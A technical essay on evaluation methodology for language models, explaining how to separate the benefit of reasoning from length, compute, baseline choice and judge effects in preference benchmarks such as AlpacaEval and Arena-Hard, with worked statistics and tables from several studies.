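# Separating the Benefit of Reasoning from Length, Compute and Judge Visibility in Preference Evaluations

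## What a win rate shows, and the rival explanations for a gain

Developers often want to know which of two language models gives better answers to requests with no single correct answer, such as requests for a poem, a meal plan or advice on soil for a cactus. They usually run a preference evaluation, in which both models answer the same prompts and a human or machine judge picks the answer it prefers. In many of these evaluations, a model that writes out some reasoning first beats a model that answers immediately.

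Wu, Lan and colleagues (2024), in *Thinking LLMs*, trained one copy of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, to write a thought before each response and another copy to respond directly. The thinking copy scored 52.5% on the benchmark AlpacaEval, against 48.4% for the direct copy, and 37.3% against 33.0% on a second benchmark, Arena-Hard. Bhaskar, Ye and Chen (2025), in *Language Models that Think, Chat Better*, report similar gains across many more pairs of models. Reasoning may have made the answers better, but a gain of four points could also come from longer answers, from the extra computation used to write a thought, or, where the judge can read the thoughts, from the impression they make, and some of it could be luck.

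Here, a thought is text that a model generates before its answer and that software can separate from the answer. The rest of the output is the response, which is meant for the user. A thinking model writes a thought before every response. A direct model writes only the response, but it can still reason there, where the user reads it.

### How verdicts become a win rate

For each prompt, the judge compares the two models' responses and returns 1 if it prefers model A's, 0 if it prefers model B's, and ½ for a tie. The win rate of A over B is the average of these scores across the prompts. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) note in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* that win rates are easy to interpret because swapping the models turns w% into (100 − w)% and a model scores 50% against itself.

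Not all judges give verdicts in this form. AlpacaEval's judge returns a probability. Others use a five-step scale from much better to much worse, which Wu and colleagues scored as 1, 0.75, 0.5, 0.25 and 0 in one of their tests. Under that rule, a model that narrowly wins 60% of the prompts and narrowly loses the rest gets a win rate of 55%, so comparing two published win rates requires knowing how each was scored.

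The prompts are only a sample of what users might ask, and another sample would give a somewhat different win rate. The standard error measures how different. For a win rate p, written as a fraction, on n prompts,

SE = √(p(1 − p)/n),

and a 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side, as Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, sets out. Near p = 0.5 the standard error is 7.1 percentage points with 50 prompts, 3.5 with 200, 2.2 with 500 and 1.8 with 805. Halving it takes four times as many prompts.

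Sampling error can be large relative to the gains being measured. Bhaskar and colleagues ran a blind human evaluation on 50 prompts, and their thinking model beat its direct counterpart 62% of the time. The standard error is √(0.62 × 0.38/50), or 6.9 points, so the 95% interval runs from about 48.5% to 75.5%. The result favors the thinking model, but the interval includes 50%, so it does not rule out an even match.

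The formula assumes verdicts of 0 or 1. With ties or other fractional verdicts, it gives an interval that is too wide, so Miller recommends computing the variance from the verdicts themselves. For example, with 40 wins, 30 ties and 30 losses, the win rate is 55%, and the standard error is 5.0 points by the formula but 4.2 when computed from the verdicts. The formula's n is the number of prompts. A judge that reads every pair twice, once in each order, produces twice as many verdicts but no new prompts, so treating the verdicts as independent makes the interval too narrow.

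### Fixed references and head-to-head matches

The opening example compares each copy of Llama with a fixed reference model, as the common benchmarks do, rather than comparing the two copies with each other.

AlpacaEval has 805 fairly simple instructions and uses GPT-4 Turbo as both the reference and the judge. *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (Li, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) describes Arena-Hard, which has 500 harder prompts from Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote between anonymous models. Arena-Hard's reference is an older GPT-4, and its judge compares each pair of answers in both orders on a five-step scale. WildBench (Lin, Deng and colleagues, 2024) has 1,024 tasks from real conversations with chatbots and gives the judge a checklist for each task.

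WildBench reports an average of the judge's verdicts rather than a win rate. Each verdict runs from +1 (much better) to −1 (much worse), the average covers three reference models, and 0 means parity. Bhaskar and colleagues use a single GPT-4 reference and a scale from −100 to 100. One of their thinking models scores 50.4 and its direct counterpart 42.0. Halving these scores and adding 50 puts parity at 50, as in a win rate. The scores become 75.2 and 71.0, and the gap falls from 8.4 points to 4.2. Averaging raw points across WildBench and the other two benchmarks therefore gives WildBench gains double weight.

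With a fixed reference, a leaderboard needs only one set of matches for each new model. But the gap between two models' scores is not a head-to-head win rate. Suppose models A and B both beat the reference on the same 50 prompts out of 100 and lose on the other 50. Their scores are equal, but A's response could be better than B's on every prompt without changing any verdict against the reference.

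Converting two models' scores against a common reference into a head-to-head win rate requires a statistical model of how strength turns into wins. The usual choice is the Bradley–Terry model, which Li and colleagues use for Arena-Hard's rankings. It assigns each model a single strength and implies that the odds of A beating B equal A's odds against the reference divided by B's. Scores of 52.5% and 48.4% then correspond to a head-to-head win rate of about 54%. Scores of 5% and 2.5% correspond to 67%, even though the gap is smaller, because a point near either end of the scale reflects a larger difference in strength than a point in the middle.

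The gap also has its own standard error. If the two AlpacaEval scores were independent, it would be √(SE_A² + SE_B²), or 2.5 points, and the interval for the gain of 4.1 would run from −0.8 to 9.0. They are not independent, because both copies answered the same prompts, and a prompt on which one beats the reference is probably a good one for the other too. Miller gives the paired version:

SE = √(SE_A² + SE_B² − 2r × SE_A × SE_B),

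where r is the correlation between the two models' verdicts. With r = 0.5, a value Miller uses for illustration, the standard error falls to 1.8 points and the interval runs from 0.6 to 7.6. So whether the gain clears zero depends on a correlation that one can only compute from the verdicts on each prompt. (The AlpacaEval scores here come out of a regression that adjusts for length, so the formula is a rough guide to their error.)

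None of this covers the choice of training checkpoint. The headline scores of Wu and colleagues are each copy's best across several rounds of training. On AlpacaEval, the thinking copy scored best in the third round and the direct copy in the fourth. On Arena-Hard, the thinking copy scored best in the fourth round and the direct copy in the second. Picking the best of several noisy scores inflates the results for both copies, and not necessarily by the same amount.

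A head-to-head match is usually the better design for testing whether thinking helps, because every verdict compares the pair of interest. Wu and colleagues ran one as well, with 200 new prompts in each of 20 categories. With 200 prompts, the standard error can be as high as 3.5 points, so by the simple formula a category needs a win rate of about 57% before its confidence interval excludes 50%. They found that the ranking of categories varied a lot between judges and between styles of thought, about as one would expect from samples of that size.

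### What the judge receives, and what training rewards

Wu and colleagues use string matching to separate the thought from the response. They instruct the model to begin its response after a fixed phrase or marker, and a program finds the marker and passes only the text after it to the judge. Sometimes the model leaves the marker out. Wu and colleagues treated such outputs as bad examples in training and sampled again in evaluation, which helped. A user would have received a broken answer, so anyone who resamples should report how often the marker was missing.

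Both research groups used preference training to teach their models to think. The model generates several outputs for a prompt, a reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring outputs more likely. A reward model is a language model trained on human preferences to give a response a numerical score. In both studies it scored the response alone, so a thought affected the score only through the response that followed it. Both the thinking model and the direct model learn to produce whatever the reward model scores highly, whether accuracy or bullet points, but only the thinking model uses thoughts to do so.

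### The routes from thinking to a verdict

The effect of thinking on a judge's verdict can be drawn as a diagram in which an arrow from one box to another means that the first affects the second. The box on the left represents whether the model writes a thought, and the box on the right represents the verdict. Thinking can affect the verdict through several paths.

- It can change the content of the response. A plan picks up a constraint that the user mentioned in passing, or a draft exposes a mistake.
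- It can change the length and format of the response, and judges react to both. Lin and colleagues built a correction into WildBench because language models, as judges, tend to prefer longer responses.
- It increases the number of tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes) that the model computes before the response begins. The extra computation might improve the response even if the words in the thought were irrelevant. Wu and colleagues themselves describe extra computation as the primary goal of thoughts.
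- It can change what the judge sees. A judge who reads the thought may take it as a sign of care, or be put off by its doubts and false starts.

The third route, computation, which the judge cannot see, can affect the verdict only through the content or form of the response. The fourth exists only if the evaluator shows the judge the thoughts. The first two are hard to separate because better content often takes more words.

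If a company compares this year's thinking model with last year's direct one, the new model probably also had newer data, more training and a different reward model. Each of these is a confounder, meaning that it affects both whether the model thinks and whether it wins. A fair comparison removes confounders because their influence is not part of the effect of thinking. The standard way to do this is to use a matched direct baseline, which is a direct model trained with the same prompts, reward and algorithm as the thinking model. Prompt difficulty does not confound the comparison, because both models answer the same prompts. Dubois and colleagues include the difficulty of each instruction in their regression only to make the estimate more precise.

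Visible length is a mediator because it lies on the path from thinking to the verdict. Dubois and colleagues draw it that way in their diagram, although they call it a confounder elsewhere in the same paper. Controlling for a confounder brings the estimate closer to the full effect of thinking, but controlling for length leaves out whatever part of that effect comes through length.

Let Y(1) be the verdict on a prompt when the model thinks and Y(0) the verdict when it does not. The total effect is the average of Y(1) − Y(0), with response length left free to vary. The controlled direct effect is the average of Y(1, ℓ) − Y(0, ℓ), with both responses held to length ℓ. This second quantity inspired the length adjustment in AlpacaEval, which estimates what the win rate would be if the model's responses were as long as the reference's.

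A comparison at equal length may not be what the evaluator wants, because it can remove credit for useful content as well as padding. Suppose a user asks for a week of dinners and mentions a nut allergy. One thinking model accounts for the allergy by adding 80 words of substitutions, while another adds 80 words of introduction and closing summary. If the judge prefers both to the shorter direct response, an adjustment based on length alone deducts the same credit from each, even though only the substitutions help the user. Dubois and colleagues list the equal-length premise among the limitations of their method, as a simplifying assumption about what the evaluator wants to compare.

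Adjusting for length can also raise a thinking model's score. After one round of training, the thinking model that Wu and colleagues prompted to draft and evaluate a response before answering averaged 1,431 characters per response, while the direct model averaged 2,787. If the judge favors longer responses, a raw win rate would understate the quality of that thinking model's responses.

Holding length fixed can also introduce confounding into a comparison that had none. Some prompts call for long answers and suit one of the two models, so an analyst who compares only answers of equal length is using an unrepresentative set of prompts.

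### Four questions

"Does thinking help?" can therefore mean at least four things, and each needs its own comparison.

| Question | Comparison that answers it | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Is the thinking system better for the user? | Thinking model against matched direct baseline, responses only, at their natural lengths | What the gain costs, and where it comes from |
| Is it better at equal visible length? | The same pair, with a length-controlled win rate | Whether the extra words were worth reading |
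| Is it better at equal cost? | Thinking model against a direct model with the same inference compute, for example one that draws several responses and keeps the best | Whether the content of the thoughts matters |
| Is it better because of what the thoughts say? | The thinking model with its own thoughts against the same model with placebo thoughts, text of the same length without the relevant content | Whether the gain is worth its price |

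The answers can differ without contradicting each other. Users might prefer a thinking model to a direct model at natural length, but the thinking model might lose when the direct model gets five tries for the same money. A company choosing which model to deploy needs the first and third answers but not the fourth. Claiming that reasoning improves responses requires the fourth, which even a large win over a matched baseline does not provide.

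The AlpacaEval scores from the opening example help answer the second question because they are length-controlled. The Arena-Hard scores are not, so they help answer the first, to the extent that a GPT-4 judge can stand in for users. Neither pair of scores isolates the effect of compute or of the thoughts' content, because the direct copy had one try at each prompt and the thinking copy always kept its own thoughts.

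## Choosing the model to compare against

An evaluator can compare a thinking model with the model it was trained from, with that starting model prompted to think, or with a model that went through the same training but answers directly. A thinking version of Llama-3-8B-Instruct scored 52.5% on AlpacaEval, which is a gain of 27.6, 35.2 or 4.1 points, respectively, over these three baselines. Only the 4.1-point gain is a useful estimate of the benefit of thinking, because the larger gains also include the effects of everything else the model learned in training.

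### Training a model to think without grading its thoughts

The thinking copy is trained with Thought Preference Optimization, the method Wu and colleagues introduced in *Thinking LLMs*. The method starts with an ordinary chat model, called the seed, and a prompt that asks for a thought followed by a response. Wu and colleagues tried a generic prompt, which leaves the form of the thought open, and a specific prompt, which asks for a draft response and an evaluation of that draft. Each round of training has four steps.

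1. The model writes eight outputs for each of 5,000 user instructions, with some randomness so that the outputs differ.
2. A program removes the thoughts, and a reward model scores the eight responses.
3. The program keeps the outputs with the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring responses, thoughts included, and drops the other six.
4. Training makes the whole winning output more likely and the whole losing output less likely.

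The updated model then starts another round on new instructions, for up to four rounds.

Step 4 uses direct preference optimization (DPO), a common way to train on pairs of outputs. For a winning output w and a losing output l, the loss is

−log σ(β[log(π(w)/π₀(w)) − log(π(l)/π₀(l))]),

where π(w) is the probability that the model in training assigns to w, π₀(w) is the probability under a frozen reference copy, σ is a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and β is a constant that scales the difference. The loss falls as the model shifts probability from l to w, relative to the reference copy. In the thinking copy, w includes a thought. The reward model never reads that thought, but the thought becomes more likely anyway because it came before the best of eight responses. A useless thought will sometimes come before a good response and benefit in the same way. Over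 thousands of pairs, though, thoughts that tend to improve responses should end up on the winning side more often.

Wu and colleagues trained the direct copy from the same seed, with the same reward model, instructions and loss. Its outputs contain no thoughts, so w and l are just responses.

### Splitting the gain

| Model to compare against | Its AlpacaEval score | Gain of the thinking copy | What the gain includes |
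|---|---|---|---|
| Seed, responding directly | 24.9 | 27.6 | Preference training and thinking |
| Seed, prompted to think | 17.3 | 35.2 | Preference training, including recovery from the damage done by the prompt |
| Matched direct baseline | 48.4 | 4.1 | Thinking, plus any remaining differences between the copies |

Preference training without thoughts produced 23.5 points (85%) of the 27.6-point gain over the seed, and adding thoughts produced the other 4.1. On Arena-Hard, training produced 12.4 points of the 16.7-point gain, and adding thoughts produced the other 4.3.

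How the 27.6-point gain divides between thoughts and training depends on which comes first. Adding thoughts first lowers the seed model's AlpacaEval score by 7.6 points, and training then raises it by 35.2. Both ways of dividing the gain are correct, because the value of thoughts depends on whether the model has learned to use them. The 4.1-point gain from thoughts applies to a model that has already had preference training.

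A developer who tests thinking by adding a line to the prompt is measuring the 7.6-point loss. Bhaskar and colleagues found a larger loss when they prompted Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, a much bigger model, to plan before responding. Its AlpacaEval score fell from 42.0 to 21.8, and its WildBench score from 16.3 to −14.5. Years of work have gone into making such models good at responding directly, so a version prompted to think is a poor substitute for a thinking model and a weak baseline to compare one against.

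The matched comparison in *Thinking LLMs* is less favorable to thinking when all the set-ups are included. Wu and colleagues varied the reward model, the training instructions and the thought prompt. ArmoRM is a reward model that scores one response at a time, and STE is a larger judge that compares two. The training instructions were either synthetic ones written by another language model or human ones from UltraFeedback. The scores below are from after the fourth round, and each cell lists the direct copy first.

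| Reward model and instructions | Thought prompt | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| STE, synthetic | Generic | 42.6 / 46.8 | 33.2 / 24.3 |
| ArmoRM, synthetic | Generic | 48.1 / 51.1 | 30.4 / 30.1 |
| ArmoRM, UltraFeedback | Generic | 48.4 / 50.2 | 32.2 / 31.8 |
| ArmoRM, UltraFeedback | Specific | 48.4 / 50.8 | 32.2 / 37.3 |

The thinking copy leads in all four set-ups on AlpacaEval but trails in three of the four on Arena-Hard. Two of those deficits are under half a point, too small to distinguish from zero with 500 prompts. The STE deficit is 8.9 points, about three times its standard error even under the cautious assumption that the two scores are independent. The specific prompt, which produced the headline result, gives the thinking copy its only lead on Arena-Hard. That lead is 5.1 points, only about 1.7 times its standard error under the same assumption.

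Length may explain part of the disagreement between the benchmarks, since the AlpacaEval scores adjust for it and these Arena-Hard scores do not. On Arena-Hard, thinking helped with one of the two thought prompts under the better reward model, so those results support a narrower claim than the headline one.

### Matched baselines at a larger scale

Bhaskar and colleagues call their method reinforcement learning with model-rewarded thinking. For every thinking model, they also trained a direct model in the same setting as a matched baseline. Their main experiments start from four models. Two are base models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, which have learned to continue text but not to chat. The other two are the Instruct versions of these models, which Meta and Alibaba had already trained to chat.

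Training had two stages. The first, a warm start, taught the format by imitation. The teacher, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, wrote a plan and a response for each of about 6,000 prompts. The thinking model learned to reproduce both, and the direct model learned from the same responses without the plans.

Reinforcement learning follows, on about 7,500 requests taken from real conversations with chatbots. The main algorithm is group relative policy optimization (GRPO). For each prompt, the current model writes eight outputs, and the reward model scores the responses. Each output's advantage is its reward minus the average of the eight,

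Aᵢ = rᵢ − (r₁ + … + r₈)/8,

and training makes outputs with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely. GRPO therefore learns from all eight outputs, while Thought Preference Optimization keeps only the best and the worst.

The table gives the direct model's score first and the thinking model's second. The AlpacaEval scores are length-controlled, and the Arena-Hard scores are from version 2 of Arena-Hard and are adjusted for style. The gap is the difference between the two chat averages.

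| Backbone | Stage | WildBench | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard | Chat average | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Warm start | −10.6 / −1.6 | 26.8 / 29.7 | 5.1 / 6.5 | 7.1 / 11.5 | 4.4 |
| | After GRPO | 33.2 / 38.1 | 46.7 / 52.3 | 16.3 / 15.9 | 32.1 / 35.4 | 3.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Warm start | −0.9 / 12.0 | 28.8 / 33.9 | 8.0 / 10.6 | 12.0 / 18.8 | 6.8 |
| | After GRPO | 28.9 / 31.0 | 51.0 / 54.0 | 13.1 / 19.1 | 31.0 / 34.7 | 3.7 |
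| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Warm start | 12.1 / 14.3 | 33.5 / 34.5 | 9.9 / 9.5 | 18.5 / 19.4 | 0.9 |
| | After GRPO | 42.0 / 50.4 | 45.6 / 58.7 | 19.9 / 22.9 | 35.8 / 44.0 | 8.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Warm start | 12.6 / 18.7 | 28.6 / 33.7 | 10.0 / 10.9 | 17.1 / 21.1 | 4.0 |
| | After GRPO | 37.4 / 46.3 | 41.6 / 50.5 | 16.3 / 20.8 | 31.8 / 39.2 | 7.4 |

All four thinking models finished ahead on chat, but they gained their leads in different ways. With Llama-3.1-8B, the thinking model was 4.4 points ahead after the warm start. Reinforcement learning then added 23.9 points to the thinking model and 25.0 to the direct one, which left a gap of 3.3. A change of about one point is too small to show that the gap shrank, but the gap clearly did not grow. In this pair, the advantage appears to come from imitating the teacher's plans.

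With Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the warm start produced almost no gap between the thinking and direct models. Reinforcement learning then added 17.3 points to the direct model and 24.6 to the thinking model, so nearly all of the final 8.2-point gap appeared at that stage. One would expect this pattern if the model were learning which thoughts lead to better responses. The two Qwen models show the same pattern, with a smaller gap after reinforcement learning for the base model than for the Instruct version.

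WildBench's wider scale gives it double weight. Halving its differences to correct for this doesn't change the pattern. The gaps become 2.9 points before reinforcement learning and 2.6 after for Llama-3.1-8B, and 0.6 before and 6.8 after for its Instruct version.

Outside chat, the results are mixed. On a creative-writing benchmark, the direct Llama-3.1-8B scores 84.2 and the thinking version 80.9, but the thinking model scores higher with the other three backbones. On MMLU-Redux, a test of general knowledge, the direct model scores higher with three of the four.

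### How far the result depends on the recipe

The warm start makes it hard to separate the value of thinking from the value of Gemini's plans. Bhaskar and colleagues also trained the two base models without a warm start, using only a prompt to set the format. Before training, prompts with and without a planning step gave nearly equal chat averages (−28.7 and −28.4 for Llama, −20.8 and −19.8 for Qwen). After GRPO, the thinking models led by 5.8 points for Llama and 5.5 for Qwen. Because neither arm had a teacher and both started from similar scores, this is the study's best evidence that reinforcement learning alone can make thoughts useful.

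They then changed other parts of the recipe for Llama-3.1-8B. With GPT-4.1-mini as the teacher, the final gap was 3.5 points. It was 5.9 with a stronger reward model and 6.0 with a weaker one, although both models scored poorly with the weaker one. The algorithm mattered more. The gap was 2.4 points with DPO, and there was no gap with proximal policy optimization (PPO), an older reinforcement learning algorithm, with which both models averaged 25.2.

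Four warm-started backbones and two base models without a warm start, each trained with three algorithms, give 18 matched pairs. The thinking model has the higher chat average in 17 of them and ties in one. The pairs share backbones, prompts, a reward model and judges, so they are not independent, and a bias in any of these could tilt all the pairs in the same direction. Still, the result is too consistent to be explained by a lucky training run.

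The study also contains comparisons that the thinking model wins but that provide little evidence about thinking. For example, the warm-started thinking model built on the Llama-3.1-8B base has a chat average of 35.4, against 10.1 for Meta's Instruct version, which went through a far larger training pipeline. But the direct model built the same way scores 32.1, so the result is evidence for the training recipe, and thinking contributes 3.3 points of the 25.3-point lead.

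Comparing models trained with different algorithms can change whether thinking appears to help. When Bhaskar and colleagues applied Thought Preference Optimization to the warm-started Llama-3.1-8B, the thinking model averaged 27.0. The direct model they trained with DPO averaged 19.3, and the one they trained with GRPO averaged 32.1. Thinking therefore appears to gain 7.7 points or lose 5.1, depending on which direct model is the baseline.

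### What a matched baseline leaves unmatched

A matched baseline removes the differences its designers thought of. At least four others can remain.

#### The wording of the prompt

Both thought prompts in *Thinking LLMs* begin by asking for a reply "in a comprehensive and detailed way". The tables list the direct copy's thought prompt as "None", which suggests that it received only the user's instruction, without this request for thoroughness. The request probably did not help the thinking copy by lengthening its responses, since they were shorter than the direct copy's, but it could have changed what they covered. Training the direct copy with the same opening sentence, and leaving out only the request for a thought, would remove this difference.

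The prompts that Bhaskar and colleagues used for base models come closer to this. Both the thinking and direct versions describe an assistant that responds, with no instruction to give detail, and the thinking version adds that the assistant plans first.

#### Data from a teacher

Removing Gemini's plans gives both arms the same responses to imitate. But the thinking model also learns from the text of the plans, so it gets more material from the teacher. The direct model imitates the responses without seeing the planning that produced them. Asking the teacher to respond directly for the direct arm would fix this, but the two arms would then learn from responses of different quality.

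The warm start can also hurt the baseline. It lowered the direct chat average of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct from 23.1 to 17.1, so the direct arm began reinforcement learning from a weaker model than the one Alibaba released. Skipping the warm start might give a stronger baseline, since a direct model that can already chat doesn't need training on a new format.

In *R2-Write*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured how much of the benefit of training on a teacher's output comes from its final answers. They built 3,000 writing examples in which a writer model drafts a piece, a judge model criticizes it, and the writer restates the criticism as its own reflection before revising. They trained one copy of Qwen3-8B on the reflections and final answers, and another on the final answers alone. On WritingBench, which grades writing against a set of criteria, the original model scored 71.8, the copy trained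 on answers alone scored 76.7, and the copy trained on both scored 80.7. Training on the answers thus accounts for 4.9 points of the 8.9-point gain, and adding the reflections accounts for the other 4.0. If the researchers had compared the copy trained on both only with the original model, the whole gain would have looked like a benefit of reflection.

#### Settings that suit one arm

Bhaskar and colleagues list one set of training settings for both arms. This is easy to defend, but the settings may not suit both arms equally well. A thinking model's outputs are longer, and the reward has to shape a thought as well as a response. A learning rate chosen by watching thinking models train could keep the direct model from reaching its best performance. The tie under PPO shows how much a gap can depend on one training choice.

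One arm can also get more attempts than the other. Wu and colleagues tried two thought prompts for the thinking arm and reported the better one as their headline result, but they used only one format for the direct arm. During training, they also penalized length just enough that winning responses were not longer on average than losing ones. Applying that rule to each arm separately can produce different penalties. An evaluator should give each arm the same number of trial runs and choose among each arm's runs using validation prompts that are not in the final test.

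#### Reasoning inside the response

Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their direct copy can still reason in its response. They saw this on GSM8K, a set of school math problems, where the seed showed its working without being asked and got 79.2% right. When they told the seed to output only the number, its accuracy fell to 69.7%, though it still wrote out some arithmetic. After preference training, the direct copy scored 77.6% with the ordinary prompt, and a thinking copy trained on the same instructions scored 78.2%. Both could reason before answering, so their similar scores don't show how well either would do without reasoning.

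Turning off a model's thinking mode does not stop it from reasoning in its visible response. In *Thinking Inertia*, Lei, Lin and colleagues (2026) examined the visible text that six language models wrote before their final answers. They used another model, whose labels closely matched those of human annotators, to check this text for explicit inference steps. With thinking turned off, DeepSeek-V4-Flash still wrote such steps in 99.9% of its responses to open-ended questions. Telling models to give only the answer removed the steps from some responses, but mean accuracy on these questions fell by about 15 percentage points. A direct baseline that bans visible reasoning is therefore artificially weak.

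Their open-ended questions have correct answers, so a reader can tell where the reasoning stops and the answer begins. Poems and meal plans have no such boundary, so an evaluator could instead ask a judge to label a sample of direct responses for visible reasoning, such as weighing options or correcting an earlier line, and report how often it appears.

Training can increase the amount of visible reasoning. In *The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 models on math with thinking turned off. The 8-billion-parameter model's accuracy on competition problems rose from 17% to 43%, its responses grew from 2,700 tokens to 7,200, and words such as "wait" became ten times as common. To test whether the model was drawing on its existing thinking mode, they identified a small part of its internal activity that differs between thinking and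 non-thinking modes. Resetting that part to its values from before training removed 75% of the improvement.

This result covers only math, with a reward for correct answers, and preference training might have a weaker effect. The backbones in the two main studies also had no built-in thinking mode. But anyone who builds a direct baseline from a recent model with both thinking and non-thinking modes should check whether the baseline has learned to think in its responses. If it has, the comparison tests whether a separate thought beats visible reasoning, and will probably understate the benefit of reasoning itself.

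The incentive is stronger when training gives a higher reward to correct answers produced without thinking. *Thinking-Based Non-Thinking* (2026) addresses such methods, which can teach a model to signal that it is not thinking and then reason in its response. A fixed cap on response length is a poor remedy, because a cap loose enough for hard questions lets the model reason at length on easy ones. The paper instead sets a limit for each question, based on the length of the final solution that the same model writes after thinking. An evaluator can similarly inspect direct responses that are much longer than the thinking model's responses to the same prompts.

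### Switching one model between modes

Training a matched baseline requires resources and access to the thinking model's data and recipe, and many evaluators have neither. A less demanding design uses a hybrid model, which can respond with or without a thought using the same weights (the numbers a model learns in training). In Qwen3's non-thinking mode, for example, the software inserts an empty thought and the model continues from there.

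The protocol in *Beyond Correctness* (2026), a study of models that handle images as well as text, is a good template. It runs 25 model configurations in both modes on the same 2,415 prompts and, of the available settings, changes only the reasoning control.

The first check is whether the two modes share weights. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026), which examines how language models evaluate sources, compares the two modes of three Claude 4.5 models and Qwen3 32B. It leaves out OLMo 3.1 because that model's Think and Instruct versions have separate weights. Such versions may differ in training data and amount of training, which would confound the gap between them.

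The two modes of a hybrid model share weights but may not have received equal training. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) trained a hybrid model on human preferences in both modes, then on instruction following in the non-thinking mode only. The second stage also improved how well the model followed instructions when thinking. An evaluator who switches such a model between modes is comparing two results of a complicated training process, and the developers may have put more work into one mode than the other.

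In the experiment by Zhu and colleagues, the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model initially solved 74% of the problems with thinking on and 17% with it off, a gap of 57 points. Training in the non-thinking mode raised the lower score to 43% and cut the gap to 31 points. Part of the original gap clearly came from too little training in the non-thinking mode. The 31-point gap is not a matched estimate either, because the thinking mode received no extra training.

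Comparing the same model with thinking on and off estimates how much thinking helps that model as it stands, which is what a user choosing a setting needs to know. Comparing against a matched baseline estimates what a developer gains by training a model to think instead of training it to respond directly.

On open-ended writing, recent comparisons between thinking and non-thinking modes show small score differences, close to those between separate models. Liu and colleagues tested three pairs on two writing benchmarks, WritingBench and HelloBench, and on the AIME 2025 math competition. The non-thinking score comes first.

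| Pair | What differs | WritingBench | HelloBench | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | System prompt only | 71.2 / 71.8 | 71.9 / 72.2 | 20.9 / 67.3 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B Instruct and Thinking | Separate weights | 78.2 / 79.1 | 79.8 / 80.4 | 24.6 / 73.9 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 and R1-0528 | Separate models | 78.8 / 79.0 | 77.4 / 78.0 | 43.9 / 87.5 |

Thinking adds less than one point on either writing benchmark and more than 40 points on the math competition. The writing differences are so small that they could be noise. The writing scores are also grades against criteria, so they are not directly comparable with win rates.

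The thinking models were trained differently, which may explain why these results seem to conflict with the gains found with matched baselines. Wu and colleagues rewarded their models for good responses to everyday requests, as did Bhaskar and colleagues. Liu and colleagues found that the reasoning models they examined mostly planned when writing, and rarely did the checking and backtracking that helped them with math. Bhaskar and colleagues also found that thinking models trained mainly on math did badly on chat. Qwen3-8B gained almost nothing from its own thoughts but 4.0 points from training on reflections about writing. A small effect from switching modes may therefore only mean that the model wasn't trained to think about that kind of task.

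## Controlling for the length of the visible answer

Asking a model for a longer or shorter answer can change its win rate by tens of points. Dubois and colleagues ran six models on AlpacaEval three times: with no extra instruction, with a request to be as concise as possible without leaving out necessary information, and with a request for as much detail as possible. GPT-4 Turbo, the benchmark's reference model, scores 50% with no extra instruction, and it scored 22.9% when asked to be concise and 64.3% when asked for detail. Length control, a regression that estimates the win rate for answers of equal length, narrowed that range to 41.9–51.6%.

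Each cell in the table gives the raw win rate first and the length-controlled win rate second.

| Model | Concise | Standard | Verbose |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 22.9 / 41.9 | 50.0 / 50.0 | 64.3 / 51.6 |
| Mixtral 8x7B Instruct | 13.7 / 23.0 | 18.3 / 23.7 | 24.6 / 23.2 |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 9.4 / 21.6 | 15.8 / 30.2 | 23.2 / 33.8 |
| Claude 2.1 | 9.2 / 18.2 | 15.7 / 25.3 | 24.4 / 30.3 |
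| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 7.4 / 15.8 | 9.2 / 19.3 | 12.8 / 22.0 |
| Alpaca 7B | 2.0 / 4.5 | 2.6 / 5.9 | 2.9 / 6.8 |

The controlled scores still depend on the instruction. Claude 2.1's score varies by 12 points, and some of that variation may reflect real differences in quality, since a concise answer can leave out something the user wanted.

Asking for detail changes the six length-controlled scores by between −0.5 and +5.0 points compared with the standard prompt. The prompt for the thinking copy of Llama-3-8B-Instruct includes this request, which could therefore explain its 4.1-point lead over the direct copy even after controlling for length.

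### The regression, term by term

For each prompt, the regression predicts the probability that a model beats the reference as

P = logistic(θ + φ × tanh(Δ/s) + ψ × γ),

where logistic(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z) turns any number into a probability. At z = 0 the probability is 50%, and each extra unit of z multiplies the odds of winning by about 2.7.

- **Model.** θ is the model's strength relative to the reference, after the other two terms have accounted for length and difficulty.
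- **Length.** Δ is the length of the model's response minus the length of the reference's, and s is the standard deviation of that difference across prompts. The tanh function is 0 at equal length, 0.76 at one standard deviation and 0.96 at two, and it never exceeds 1. Extra length therefore counts for less and less. The coefficient φ sets how strongly length moves the verdict.
- **Instruction.** γ describes how hard the prompt is for the reference, and ψ describes how closely this model's results follow that difficulty.

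Dubois and colleagues fit the regression in two stages. They first fit all the models on the leaderboard together, with ψ fixed at 1, to estimate γ for each of the 805 prompts. They then keep those values and fit θ, φ and ψ for each model separately, using the probabilities the judge returned. Because each model has its own fit, adding a new model does not change the older scores.

The controlled win rate is the average of logistic(θ + ψ × γ) over the 805 prompts, with Δ set to zero on every prompt to remove the length term. Swapping the two models reverses the sign of every term, so their controlled win rates add up to 100%, as ordinary win rates do.

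This example uses a model with θ = 0.2 and φ = 0.6 and leaves out the instruction term. On a prompt where the model's response is one standard deviation longer than the reference's, the length term is 0.6 × 0.76, or 0.46, so the predicted win rate is logistic(0.66), or 65.9%. Without the length term, it is logistic(0.2), or 55.0%. If the response were one standard deviation shorter, the raw prediction would be 43.6%, and the controlled one would still be 55.0%.

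Real adjustments can be larger. On the March 2024 leaderboard, the June 2023 version of GPT-4 averaged 1,140 characters per response and had a raw win rate of 15.8%. A preference-trained Mistral model from Snorkel averaged 2,616 characters and won 34.9%. After length control, their win rates were 30.2% and 30.0%.

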